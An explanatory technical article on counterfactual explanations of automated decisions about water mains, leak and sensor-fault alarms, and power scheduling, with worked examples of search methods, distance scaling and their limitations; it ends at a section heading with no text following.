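# Counterfactual explanations of automated infrastructure decisions, and whether they reveal a model's limitations

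## What a counterfactual explanation is and which infrastructure decisions it explains

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states a change to the system's inputs that would have changed the decision, usually the smallest such change. Researchers first developed the idea for decisions about people, such as loan decisions. Some have since applied it to water networks, power grids and ageing equipment, where software helps choose which pipe to replace or which generator to run.

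The replacement of water mains is a simple case. The Suffolk County Water Authority, a utility on Long Island, has 6,100 miles of mains and about 500 breaks a year. According to WSHU's *Suffolk County Water Authority uses AI to prevent water main breaks* (2026), it has bought software that takes in past breaks, pipe age and material, soil chemistry, weather and land use, and scores how likely each main is to break. Suppose a system of this kind puts a cast-iron main from 1958 on next year's replacement list. The engineer who has to approve the job might see this:

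> This main is on the list because its likelihood-of-failure score is 0.71, above the cut-off of 0.60. With one recorded break in the past ten years instead of three, its score would have been 0.58 and it would not be on the list.

The main and its numbers are hypothetical, but the form of the explanation is standard. The factual case is the set of inputs when the system made the decision (cast iron, 1958, three breaks). The target outcome is the alternative decision that the changed inputs must produce, here "not on the list". Whoever sets up the search chooses which inputs can change, called the changeable inputs, and holds the rest fixed. The distance is the measure of how large a change is, which determines whether two fewer breaks is a smaller change than, say, twenty fewer years of age. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, here every combination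 that scores exactly 0.60. The operator is the person who runs or maintains the infrastructure and acts on the system's output, here the engineer.

### The same main under feature attribution

Feature attribution, the better-known way to explain a single output, assigns each input a share of that output. For the main from 1958, it might start from an average main's score of 0.28 and add 0.20 for the three breaks, 0.12 for cast iron, 0.07 for corrosive soil and 0.04 for age, to reach 0.71. The engineer learns that the break history contributed most, but not whether one fewer break would have taken the main off the list. The shares only divide up the score the model gave, and a model can respond very unevenly to changes in an input.

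A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different decision, but leaves out nearly everything else about how the decision was made. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) gives the example of a woman whom a bank has refused a mortgage. "Your credit score was too low" tells her why she was refused, while "Earn $10,000 more" tells her what to do. The second is a counterfactual, which by the paper's account does not explicitly answer why the decision was made.

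A counterfactual explanation can mislead by what it leaves out. Soil and material both raised the main's score, but the sentence on the engineer's screen mentions neither. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which introduced the method, reports this problem with a model that predicted law students' grades partly from their race. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which exposed the model's dependence on it. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same model had scored them. So the inputs that an explanation changes did matter to the decision, but the inputs it leaves unchanged may have mattered too.

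In return, anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by entering one break instead of three and seeing whether the score drops to 0.58. Some attribution methods can't be tested this directly, because they fit a simple approximation to the model around the case at hand and calculate the shares from that approximation. Wachter and colleagues object that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for other cases, and that the importance it assigns to an input can vary widely even when there is only one input.

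A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. The same main might also leave the list if it were ductile iron or lay in sandy soil. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend showing several different counterfactuals where that helps, since the nearest change may involve something the reader cannot alter or does not care about.

### From loan applicants to operators

Wachter and colleagues wrote for people subject to a decision. They addressed the dispute over whether the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. The researchers wanted an explanation that a company could give without disclosing how its model works, and that would help the person understand the decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them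 what to change to get a better result next time.

They took the form from the philosophy of knowledge. On this view, a fact explains someone's belief if the person would not hold the belief were the fact different. They add that such statements describe only the beliefs, "which need not reflect reality", and that one can make them without knowing any causal relation between the fact and the thing believed. The same holds when the believer is a model. The sentence about the water main having one break instead of three describes only how the model scores mains, whatever the condition of the pipe.

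A change that flips the model's output is mostly enough for a loan applicant, who wants the bank's approval and will get it if the bank still uses the same model at the next application. A utility wants to prevent bursts, so lowering a main's risk score doesn't help if the main bursts anyway.

The operator must decide whether to trust the output and what to do to the asset. The original aims of counterfactual explanations carry over fairly well to the first decision. If an explanation cites three breaks, an engineer can check the work orders and may find that two of the breaks were on the main across the street. Wachter and colleagues had this use in mind when they described counterfactuals as a guide to checking one's data for errors. They did not intend their method to be enough for the second decision. They grant that experts choosing an intervention, such as doctors trying to move a patient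 out of a risk group, may eventually want counterfactuals from an accurate causal model, but they leave that work aside because such models are hard to build.

Operators can do harm by accepting a system's output when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a grid operator who trusts an AI recommendation in an emergency, omits the manual steps that a congested line needs, and so lets one overload grow into widespread outages. They argue that operators need an accurate understanding of what the AI can do, where its limits lie and how it behaves. They doubt that simple explanations provide this understanding, and would rather let operators explore the system for themselves. A counterfactual display could partly allow this if the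 operator could choose the target outcome and which inputs can change. It would have to be quick, because an overloaded line expands as it heats until it disconnects automatically, which leaves the operator limited time to act.

In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) emphasise the second decision. They argue that a maintenance system's value depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on how operators respond, and that operators need help finding the faulty component, judging how serious the fault is, choosing among repair plans and understanding the cause. They also say there is no agreement among researchers or practitioners on which explanations serve those purposes. Both papers are arguments about what operators need. Mussi and colleagues based theirs on a workshop with grid, rail and air-traffic organisations, which brings it closer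 to practice than most of this literature, but the workshop did not test explanations in a control room.

### Risk scores, alarms and schedules

The water main is an example of one kind of decision, the learned risk score for an asset. The score is based on records, most of which change slowly, and planners use it when they decide what to replace each year. They need some ranking because, as Laven writes in a University of Waterloo thesis based on more than 10 million pipe-year records, many utilities have rising break rates and not enough money to replace the pipes.

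The ranking usually combines the likelihood of a break with its consequences. Suffolk County's software scores the consequences separately, and staff can raise that score for a main that runs past a hospital or a dialysis centre. *Utilizing machine learning to prevent water main breaks* (2020), a study of the utility Western Water, multiplies likelihood by consequence to get the risk that guides investment. A counterfactual for a listed main can therefore be that it would not have been listed without the dialysis centre nearby, even though the centre has no bearing on the condition of the pipe. If the list ends where the budget runs out, the cut-off also depends on the scores of all the other mains, so a full explanation would have to hold those fixed.

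An operator has good reason to ask whether such a score deserves trust. Sugar Land, Texas, tried machine learning on data that most utilities already have, such as work orders and a basic inventory. *Probing hype between pipes* (Poudel and Surface, 2026) reports that traditional risk scores remain reliable under those conditions. *Risk-based Renewal Prioritization Models (RPM) for Potable Water Pipeline Infrastructure Systems* (Vishwakarma, 2025) reviews the methods for choosing which pipes to renew and finds that real-world validation was limited and often internal to the organisation.

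A counterfactual can explain an alarm raised from live sensor data. A typical district of a water network has flow meters at its inlets and a larger number of pressure sensors inside. In *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025) train software to estimate the pressure at each sensor from the readings of the others, so that a mismatch can raise an alarm. The operator then has to judge whether the cause is a leak, a faulty sensor or something minor. Artelt and colleagues note that operators often distrust data-driven results and may prefer their own engineering judgement. An example of a counterfactual here is that there would have been no alarm if the pressure at one sensor had been a little higher. This helps the operator diagnose the cause, because it shows which readings were out of line with the software's estimates, and by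 how much. It can't serve as advice, because repair crews can't set the pressure readings directly.

An optimiser can schedule generators without machine learning. It takes in electricity demand, the available wind and solar power, the generators' bids and the limits of the lines, and computes the cheapest output for each generator within those limits. The grid's system operator acts on the result, but other people may want it explained. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, mention the market regulator and describe the debate in Great Britain over "skips", in which the system operator passes over a unit that looks cheaper. Their explanation gives the smallest change in demand that would have led the optimiser to use the generator in question.

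### What the word "counterfactual" covers

For the 1958 main, "what if things had been different?" can mean three questions, each of which requires different evidence.

A counterfactual explanation describes only what would change the model's output. Producing one requires just the model and the factual case.

Another question is what an intervention would do in general, including its effects on other quantities. An intervention is an action that sets a quantity in the real world. For example, how many fewer breaks would the utility have each year if it relined its cast-iron mains in corrosive soil? The risk model learned which mains tend to break, but its training data may not show what relining does to them. The answer has to come from trials, engineering knowledge, or a structural causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each quantity is produced by its causes.

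The remaining question is what would have happened in this particular case. If the main bursts in January, would it have held if the utility had lowered the pressure in December? Answering this again requires a causal model, as well as everything the burst revealed about this pipe, such as that it was weaker than others of its age. Accident investigators ask this kind of question, and it is what people who study causation usually mean by a counterfactual, so the name "counterfactual explanation" wrongly suggests that the method can answer it.

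The answers can easily differ. If a clerk corrects two misfiled breaks, the model's output changes but the pipe does not. If a crew replaces the pipe, its material, age and break record all change together, whereas the explanation changed only the break count. Verma and colleagues note more generally that changing one feature in the real world affects others. A counterfactual is causally valid if making the change in the world would alter the real outcome as the explanation suggests, and the usual search for the smallest change does not guarantee this.

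How much this matters depends on the decision. An optimiser's output is the schedule itself, so if actual demand had been different, the skipped generator would have run, as long as the control room followed the optimiser. Fritz and Bukhsh describe a causal link between demand and dispatch, which is fair in that setting. A risk score or a leak alarm only estimates the state of a buried pipe, so changing the estimate does not change the pipe.

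### Kinds of model limitation

A search for counterfactuals works just as smoothly on a bad model as on a good one. The operator therefore also needs to know the conditions under which the output is wrong or unsupported, which are the model's limitations. The main kinds, with an example of each, are these:

- Unfamiliar inputs: a utility scores a main made of a plastic that hardly occurs in its break records.
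- Too few examples: burst records may carry no labels, or be too scarce to train a reliable model, as *Real-time Pipe Burst Localization in Water Distribution Networks* (2024) points out.
- An event type that the system never learned: Artelt and colleagues cover leaks and sensor faults and leave faulty valves for later work, so a classifier with only those two labels would have to call a stuck valve one or the other.
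- A missing input: last month a contractor's digger dented the main, and no field in the database records it.
- Wrong input data: a pressure sensor drifts, or the register gives the wrong year of installation.
- Reliance on a proxy: mains in one district score high because the crews there log every small repair.
- Changed conditions: a new housing estate shifts the night-time flow that a leak detector had learned as normal.
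- A simplified picture of the network: an optimiser that ignores the limits of the lines can schedule power that the lines cannot carry.

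## Computing a counterfactual for a learned risk score

Anyone computing a counterfactual explanation fixes the target outcome, chooses the changeable inputs and the distance, searches for the nearest inputs that reach the target, and runs the model on the result. The choices made before the search largely determine what the operator will read. An invented model of pipe failure is small enough to show this by hand:

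> log-odds of failure = −6 + 0.03 × age + 0.04 × pressure + 0.8 × break rate + 1.0 × inspected

Age is in years and pressure in metres (the height of the water column it would support). The break rate is recorded breaks per year, and "inspected" is 1 if a crew has inspected the pipe and 0 if not. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of failure to the probability of no failure, so log-odds of 0 mean a failure probability of 0.50.

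An inspected pipe that is 60 years old, at 60 metres of pressure, with a break rate of 1.0, has log-odds of −6 + 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 0, which is a probability of 0.50. The utility flags every pipe with a probability of 0.40 or above, so it flags this one.

### The target and the changeable inputs

A probability of 0.40 corresponds to log-odds of −0.405, so a counterfactual has to lower the log-odds by slightly more than 0.405. Dividing that amount by each feature's weight gives the change in that feature that would clear the flag on its own. The pipe could be 13.6 years younger, its pressure 10.2 metres lower, or its break rate 0.51 lower. Having no inspection on record would also clear the flag, because it lowers the log-odds by 1.0.

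A utility that wanted a safety margin might set the target at 0.30 instead. The pipe would then have to be 28.3 years younger, and no change to the break rate would be enough by itself, because the rate can't go below zero. Removing the inspection would still work, since it brings the probability down to 0.27.

Which inputs should be changeable depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer checking the records should leave age changeable, because someone may have entered the wrong installation year. A planner deciding what to do about the pipe should lock its age.

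Some real models have few inputs that a planner could change. In *An explainable machine learning approach to the prediction of pipe failure*, Hayslep, Keedwell and colleagues (2024) trained linear models, random forests (which combine the outputs of many decision trees) and neural networks on more than 290,000 pipe records from 806 districts in the UK. The inputs were each pipe's length, diameter, volume, age, material and estimated number of customers. They knew that pressure affects leakage but had no pressure data. If a planner locked every input that a crew can't alter without replacing the pipe, a search on such a model could change only the number of customers. The invented model includes pressure partly to give a utility something it could adjust.

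### The distance

Ranking the four changes by their raw size reflects only the units. The break-rate change is the smallest (0.51) and the age change the largest (13.6), but the age change would be 1.36 if the register stored age in decades.

Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

> d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

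x is the factual case and x′ the counterfactual. An input's MAD is the median of the absolute differences between each case's value and the median value. Suppose five pipes have pressures of 44, 52, 60, 68 and 80 metres. The median is 60, the differences from it are 16, 8, 0, 8 and 20, and the MAD is 8. If a clerk types 800 instead of 80, the MAD is still 8, but the standard deviation increases more than twentyfold. Because the distance between x and x′ divides each input's change by its MAD, a large change in an input that varies a lot between pipes can add little to the distance.

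Scaling can determine whether the counterfactual makes sense. Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give an average predicted result to a law student with a grade average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48. With unscaled squared distances, the search changed the grade average to −1.6 and barely changed the exam score, because grades span a much smaller range. With the MAD-scaled distance, it left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

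The formula fails when an input has the same value in most cases, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. If most pipes have no inspection on record, for example, the median is 0 and so are most distances from it. Break counts have the same problem. In the study by Hayslep and colleagues, only 3.7% of pipes had a leak-related work order in 2022, so the MAD of that year's count would be zero. Someone has to set the scales for such inputs by hand. In the table, the scales for age and pressure stand for MADs, and those for break rate and inspection are set by hand.

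| Single change | Probability afterwards | Scale | Scaled distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.6 years younger | 0.399 | 15 | 0.91 |
| Not inspected | 0.269 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10.2 m less pressure | 0.399 | 8 | 1.28 |
| Break rate lower by 0.51 | 0.399 | 0.3 | 1.70 |

When every input can change, the closest counterfactual is the younger pipe. If the planner locks age, the closest becomes "this pipe would not be flagged if nobody had inspected it", which is bad advice, since skipping an inspection does nothing for the pipe. If the planner locks inspection too, the closest is 10.2 metres less pressure, which a utility might be able to arrange. The model and the pipe are the same in all three cases, but an operator who sees only one counterfactual could form a quite different idea of what drives the score depending on which one they see.

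The hand-set scale for inspection matters just as much. If it were above about 1.1, "not inspected" would be the closest counterfactual with nothing locked. The same happens if the target moves from 0.40 to 0.30, because the distance for the age change is then 1.89, while the distance for the inspection change is still 1.00. An explanation display should probably show the target, the locked inputs and the scales, because readers can't infer them from the counterfactual sentence alone.

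Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce short explanations. For this pipe, the smallest change that clears the flag under that distance alters only age. Minimising the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, with the same scales, would instead give a pipe 7.6 years younger, with 2.9 metres less pressure and a break rate lower by 0.08. That combination has a Euclidean distance of 0.68, against 0.91 for age alone, but the engineer has to consider three small changes at once, all of which are needed to clear the flag.

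### The search

Wachter and colleagues combine the target and the distance in one quantity to minimise:

> λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed inputs, y′ is the target output, and λ sets the weight given to missing the target relative to moving further from the factual case. With a small λ, the minimum stays near the factual case and misses the target. The procedure solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, it keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the inputs.

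A linear model such as the invented one hardly needs a search, because dividing by the weights gives the counterfactual. For other models, the method depends mainly on the type of model and how much access the analyst has to it.

**Gradient search** suits neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. It calculates how a small change in each input affects the quantity above, moves all the changeable inputs slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and report that any optimiser able to train the model seems to work equally well. Because the search can get stuck at a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

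A gradient search treats yes/no inputs as continuous, so it can return meaningless values. For the flagged pipe, it would find that "inspected = 0.59" clears the flag at a distance of only 0.41, which is closer than any change in the table, but the input can only be 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with race, which their data coded as 0 or 1 and the search set to 0.9 for one student and −0.4 for another. They ran the search once with the input fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. For the pipe, the run with inspection fixed at 1 gives the age change at a distance of 0.91 and the other run gives 1.00, so the age change is kept. The number of runs doubles with each additional yes/no input, so this method soon becomes impractical.

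**Mixed-integer programming** suits random forests and other models made of decision trees. A tree sorts cases into boxes and gives every case in a box the same score, so small changes usually have no effect and gradient search doesn't work. A mixed-integer program describes the trees exactly. Each box gets a variable that is 1 if the pipe falls into it and 0 otherwise, and constraints tie these variables to the pipe's inputs. A solver then finds the smallest change that brings the combined score below the cut-off. If the solver runs to completion, it proves either that no smaller change would work or that the target can't be reached. The method also handles yes/no and whole-number inputs directly. Solving time can grow quickly with the number and depth of the trees, which matters less for an annual replacement list than for a live alarm.

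**Swarm search** needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a vendor's software that returns only a score. Kovalev and Utkin (2020), in *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models*, used a version in which 2,000 candidate points move for 1,000 rounds, each drawn towards the best point it has found and the best that any of them has found. They tested it on artificial data with a model for which they could calculate the exact answer. The swarm's results matched the exact ones almost perfectly with two inputs and were within about 0.02 of them with 20. On a random forest, where no exact answer was available, they compared the swarm with the best of a million random points. With 20 inputs, the swarm's counterfactuals were clearly closer, for example at a distance of 0.56 instead of 0.88. Each explanation requires some two million runs of the model.

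**Picking a real past case** means returning the nearest recorded pipe that the model does not flag. Suppose the register contains an inspected pipe that is 50 years old, at 57 metres, with a break rate of 0.9. The model gives it a probability of 0.38, and its distance from the flagged pipe is 1.38. It is further away than the age change, and matching it would change three inputs instead of one, but the engineer can look up its work orders. This method suits utilities with large registers but works poorly for a pipe with few comparable neighbours. A real case can also be a starting point for another method. Kovalev and Utkin put the nearest qualifying case into the swarm and kept the search within that distance, so the result could not be worse than the real case.

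**Generative models** suit inputs that vary together, such as readings from dozens of sensors. The analyst trains a second model on past data to turn a short list of numbers into a full set of realistic inputs, then searches over those numbers for a counterfactual. Because the second model generates every candidate, each one should look roughly like the data. However, the explanation then depends on two learned models, and the second may reproduce rare cases poorly, which in maintenance are often the failures.

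**DiCE** (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, searches for several counterfactuals at once. It minimises their average miss from the target plus their average distance from the factual case, minus a reward for differing from one another. The reward is the determinant of a table whose entries are 1 / (1 + the distance between two counterfactuals). For two counterfactuals, this is 1 minus the square of the entry for that pair. "13.6 years younger" and "14.6 years younger" would get a reward of 0.12, while "13.6 years younger" and "10.2 metres less pressure" would get 0.90. Such a set suits an operator who has several possible actions, and it would have shown the planner the pressure option before anyone locked age and inspection. The analyst still has to choose how many counterfactuals to show and how much weight to give their differences.

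These methods assume a model that takes inputs and returns a score. Explaining a schedule produced by an optimiser requires a search with a second optimisation nested inside it.

### Running the model on the result

The last step is to enter the counterfactual into the model exactly as the operator will read it, because rounding alone can make it false. The flagged pipe needs an age change of 13.52 years to leave the list. A display that rounded this to 13.5 would be wrong, because a 13.5-year change gives a probability of 0.4001, which keeps the pipe on the list. If the register stores age in whole years, the smallest change that works is 14 years.

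The Wachter objective can stop on the wrong side of the cut-off because it rewards getting close to the target, even without crossing it. When Wachter and colleagues searched for inputs that would give a risk score of 0.5 in a diabetes model, the counterfactuals they reported scored 0.51. The difference hardly matters in an explanation for a patient, but a pipe that had to score below 0.5 would still be flagged. One fix is to aim slightly past the cut-off. Another, used by Kovalev and Utkin, is to replace the squared term with a penalty that applies only while the output falls short.

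A counterfactual that passes has passed for one version of the model, and retraining can move the boundary.

### Risk expressed as survival time

Many maintenance models estimate when an asset will fail rather than whether it will. Most assets in the records haven't failed yet, so the analyst knows only a minimum lifetime for each. Statisticians call such records censored. Survival models can learn from them and produce a survival curve, which gives the probability that the asset lasts beyond each future date. A curve has no obvious cut-off, so the target outcome for a counterfactual is harder to choose.

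Kovalev and Utkin looked for a counterfactual whose mean time to failure, the area under the curve, is at least r longer than the factual one. They proved that this problem is easy to solve for the Cox model, a survival model that multiplies a common baseline failure rate by the exponential of a weighted sum of the inputs. A higher weighted sum gives a shorter mean time to failure, so the mean is at least r longer exactly when the weighted sum is no higher than some value u. The invented pipe model leads to the same kind of condition, with a limit of −0.405, and a standard solver finds the nearest point that meets it. For other survival models, they used the swarm.

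The mean is a questionable target, though. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), a review, argues that a difference in mean time has little practical significance and can mislead, partly because the mean can't account for censoring or for effects that change over time. It reports the argument that practitioners such as doctors like a single number, but considers ease of computation the mean's main advantage. To see how the mean can mislead, suppose one pump is certain to fail in 20 years and another is equally likely to fail after 1 year or after 39. Both have a mean of 20 years, but a sensible planner would treat them differently.

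Alabdallah, Jakubowski and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Survival Models through Counterfactual Explanations*, instead group the predicted curves into clusters that differ significantly in survival, then look for input changes that move a case from one cluster to another. On a public dataset of machines, they found eight clusters. Moving from the worst to the best required changing the supplier and the operating team, but not the pressure, moisture or temperature. They found this only after adding a penalty for inputs unlike the training data. Without the penalty, their swarm search gave machines invalid codes for supplier and team, similar to the value of 0.59 for whether the pipe had been inspected.

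They also show that locking an input with no good substitute can leave no counterfactual, whereas locking the invented pipe's age only changed the counterfactual. On a medical dataset with ten clusters, they locked the patient's age and asked for a move from the worst cluster to the best. No permitted change could achieve it, so the search returned the nearest cases it could reach, which were in two other clusters. A display that showed these cases without saying that they missed the target would mislead its reader.

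*SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to sensor histories. The target is a percentage increase in predicted remaining life, and only the most recent stretch of the changeable inputs may be altered. A gradient search minimises the shortfall from the target plus penalties for the size of the change, sudden jumps between readings, and moving further from typical training data. It aims somewhat beyond the target. The method then restores the inputs to their original values one at a time, starting with the least changed, and runs the model after each. An input stays restored if the prediction still meets the target. This builds the check into the method and removes unnecessary changes.

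Karazian and colleagues' main test used records from more than 33,000 Scania trucks, where the changeable inputs were eight counters of vehicle activity. The method reached a 5% increase in predicted life in 37.9% of tested cases, and a 50% increase in 15.2%. The restoring step achieved little here, since the average result for the 5% target still altered 84% of the counters. The truck they present in detail is therefore a favourable example, because its counterfactual altered only three of the eight. They report its new predicted life as 96.97 cycles in the text, above the target of 92.57, but as 92.52 in the plot's caption, which would be just below the target.

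On simulated jet engines with recorded flight profiles, the method achieved a 10% increase in the model's prediction in 92% of cases and a 50% increase in none. Karazian and colleagues explain that the larger increases would have needed unrealistic changes, which the method penalizes. If so, an operator can still learn from a failed search that the method found no modest change in recent use that would alter the prediction much. Karazian and colleagues call the changes actionable interventions, but no one tested whether driving a truck differently made the part last longer.

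### Properties that no method can combine

Some shortcomings would remain with a perfect search. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, wrote down nine desirable properties of a method and proved that seven combinations of them are impossible. The most relevant combination for operators has three members:

- Success: the method gives at least one explanation for every case.
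- Novelty: the explanation mentions only values that the case doesn't already have.
- Strong validity: every case with the values in the explanation gets a different decision, whatever its other inputs.

A small example shows why strong validity and novelty conflict. Suppose a system uses only a main's material (iron or plastic) and soil (sand or clay), and flags every main except plastic ones in sand. For an iron main in sand, "if it were plastic, it would not be flagged" is true, but a plastic main in clay is still flagged, so the explanation fails strong validity. "If it were plastic and in sand" holds for every main, but it fails novelty because this main is already in sand. "If it were in clay" doesn't change the decision. No explanation here has both properties, so a method that requires both must sometimes return nothing.

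Amgoud and Cooper show that all methods that pick the closest alternative give up strong validity. These methods guarantee only that the stated change works for the case in question, with its other inputs unchanged. The flagged pipe would come off the list if it were 46.4 years old. Another pipe of that age, with the same break rate and an inspection but 80 metres of pressure, has a probability of 0.60 and stays on the list. The explanation is correct for the flagged pipe, but an engineer would be wrong to read it as a rule about all pipes under 47 years old.

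Another impossible combination is to always give an explanation, use only new values, avoid empty explanations, and give the same explanations to all cases with the same decision, a consistency that operators might expect. In the small example, the system flags both the iron main in sand and a plastic main in clay. Any value that is new to one of them already belongs to the other, so they can't share an explanation. Two engineers with flagged mains may therefore receive opposite-sounding advice even when the method is working properly.

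Amgoud and Cooper suggest that people may be better served by a different kind of explanation, which names the present values that the decision depends on. For a plastic main in sand, one would be "it is off the list because it is plastic; with any other material it would be on it". These explanations are short and hold for any replacement value, but some cases have no such explanation. Amgoud and Cooper base their suggestion on earlier research into what people prefer, and did not test these explanations on anyone.

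Their proofs cover inputs with a finite number of possible values, such as the whole years and rounded pressures in a register. The nine properties don't include closeness or plausibility, so the theorems don't establish how far a method has to trade one against the other. Amgoud and Cooper note that even methods that look for the closest alternative can no longer be guaranteed to return an answer once some inputs are locked, as the patients' age was.

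## Explaining leak and sensor-fault alarms in water networks

Unlike a pipe's risk score, which comes from one model, an alarm in a water network may come from about thirty, each estimating the pressure at one sensor. A single fault can make several of these estimates disagree with the measured pressures at once, so an explanation that covers only one model can attribute the alarm to the wrong sensor. Artelt and colleagues designed their 2025 method to address this problem and tested it in simulation.

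### How the software raises an alarm

Each estimate comes from a virtual sensor, which is a linear regression on the recent readings of all the other sensors. Artelt and colleagues fit the regressions on data from a period known to be free of leaks and faults. The software raises an alarm if any estimate differs from the actual reading by more than a threshold, which they suggest setting a little above the largest difference in that period.

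In an invented district, three sensors, A, B and C, normally read the same pressure. A virtual sensor estimates each one's reading by averaging the other two, and the threshold for the difference between estimate and reading is 1 metre. The true pressure is 50 metres everywhere, but A is faulty and keeps reading 44. The estimate for A is 50, which is 6 metres above its reading. The estimates for B and C are both 47, the average of 44 and 50, which is 3 metres below their readings. All three differences exceed the threshold, although only A is faulty.

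### One explanation for all the virtual sensors

If the software explained each of these differences separately, it would attribute the difference at A to a healthy sensor. The estimate for A doesn't use A's own reading, so the only way to bring it down towards 44 is to lower B or C. For B, the software could suggest raising either A or C, since both have the same weight.

Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022), in *One Explanation to Rule them All*, proposed searching for a single change that accounts for every virtual sensor:

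> minimise (size of the change from x to x′) + λ × (sum of all ξ_i)
>
> subject to |f_i(x′) − y_i| ≤ θ_i + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0, for every sensor i

Here x holds the earlier readings used in the regressions, and x′ is the changed version. f_i(x′) is the resulting estimate for sensor i, y_i is that sensor's latest reading, which stays fixed, and θ_i is its threshold. ξ_i is the amount by which the difference between the estimate and the reading still exceeds the threshold, and λ is the penalty for each metre of excess. Without the ξ terms, there might be no change that brings every difference within its threshold.

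In the invented district, with λ set to 2, the best explanation is that A should have read 4 metres higher. That raises the estimates for B and C to 49, which is within the threshold. The estimate for A is still 6 metres out, 5 more than allowed, so the total is 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. The total would be 18 if nothing changed, and 19 if all three virtual sensors were satisfied, because A would have to rise by 9 metres while B and C each fell by 5. The penalty makes it possible to find a sensible explanation that leaves one mismatch.

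The 2022 test used 434 simulated scenarios, each with one faulty sensor, on a network with 29 pressure sensors and two flow sensors. Artelt and colleagues suspected the sensor whose reading changed most in the explanation. The joint explanation identified the faulty sensor in 97% of cases. For comparison, they computed a separate explanation for each virtual sensor and took the most frequent suspect, which was practically never right. The separate explanations changed very few readings, but nearly always pointed to the same wrong sensor. None of the scenarios contained a leak or two simultaneous faults.

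### Searching among normal readings

The 2025 method starts from a stricter aim, which is to change as few sensors as possible:

> minimise (number of sensors with a changed reading)
>
> subject to |f_i(x′) − y_i| ≤ θ_i, for every sensor i

Minimising a count is hard because in the worst case a solver has to try every combination of sensors, and 29 sensors have more than 500 million. Artelt and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the absolute changes. As with the scaled distance for risk scores, this tends to leave many inputs unchanged when the search can choose any values.

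A free search can also return impossible readings, such as negative pressures. To prevent this, the method considers only sets of readings that the sensors recorded during normal operation:

> minimise (sum over all sensors j of |x′_j − x_j|), with x′ taken from the recorded normal readings
>
> subject to |f_i(x′) − y_i| ≤ θ_i, for every sensor i

The search now picks the nearest past record that qualifies, as with the pipe register. The explanation is the list of differences between that record and the actual readings. Artelt and colleagues call this list a counterfactual event fingerprint and display it as a map of the network showing the change at each sensor.

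The restriction has drawbacks, however. Noisy readings from different times almost never match exactly, so nearly every sensor will change a little, and the operator has to judge which changes are large enough to matter. The nearest normal record may also come from an hour when demand was higher and pressure lower across the district. The fingerprint would then understate how far a leak had lowered the pressure, because the comparison isn't with the same hour without the leak.

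The constraint as printed also seems too strict. In the invented district, every normal record has the same pressure at all three sensors. The virtual sensor for A requires that pressure to be within a metre of 44, and the other two require it to be within a metre of 50, so no record can satisfy all three. The 2022 formula avoided this with the ξ terms, which the 2025 formula leaves out. Artelt and colleagues report results for sensors that lost power and read zero, so their software presumably relaxes the constraint, but they don't explain how.

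Even with a restricted search, the virtual sensors can still violate hydraulics. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that a regression can predict a negative pressure, and suggest building the physical laws into the models. They also note that a fingerprint applies to a single moment. A fault that lasts for days produces a new fingerprint at every time step, which gives an operator a lot to look through. They propose computing one fingerprint for a whole interval instead.

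### Telling a leak from a faulty sensor

A leak lowers the pressure at many sensors, while a sensor fault affects only that sensor's reading, so their fingerprints should differ. In an example on a simulated network, Artelt and colleagues gave one sensor an error proportional to the true pressure, and the largest change in the fingerprint was at that sensor. When they simulated a leak instead, the largest change was at the sensor nearest the leak, but other sensors' readings had to change too.

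Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely on the same contrast in *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*. They simulate each possible cause in a hydraulic model and check whether it reproduces the readings. A sensor fault fits well only if a few sensors give abnormal readings while their neighbours look normal. The researchers also consider surges in demand and wrongly set valves, either of which can look like a leak. Counting the affected sensors is therefore better for ruling out a sensor fault than for confirming a leak.

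Artelt and colleagues train a classifier to tell leaks from sensor faults. They simulate both in a model of the network and compute the fingerprint of every alarm to use as training data. They tried a decision tree, which applies a series of yes/no tests to the fingerprint, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar labelled fingerprints. They suggest adding an option to reject events of types missing from the simulations, such as a stuck valve.

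To show the operator what would have changed the diagnosis, the method generates another counterfactual, this time for the classifier. It searches the recorded fingerprints that the classifier assigns to the other type of event and selects the one with the smallest total difference from the present fingerprint. Suppose the present fingerprint shows that A should have read 6 metres higher and the others were right, and the classifier labels this a sensor fault. The nearest leak fingerprint might have A higher by 5, B by 3 and C by 2. The difference is −1, +3 and +2, which is hard to read because it is a change to a list of changes. It means that the classifier would have diagnosed a leak if B had also been reading 3 metres low and C 2 metres low. An engineer can check that against the live readings, or send someone with a portable gauge.

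### Results on two simulated networks

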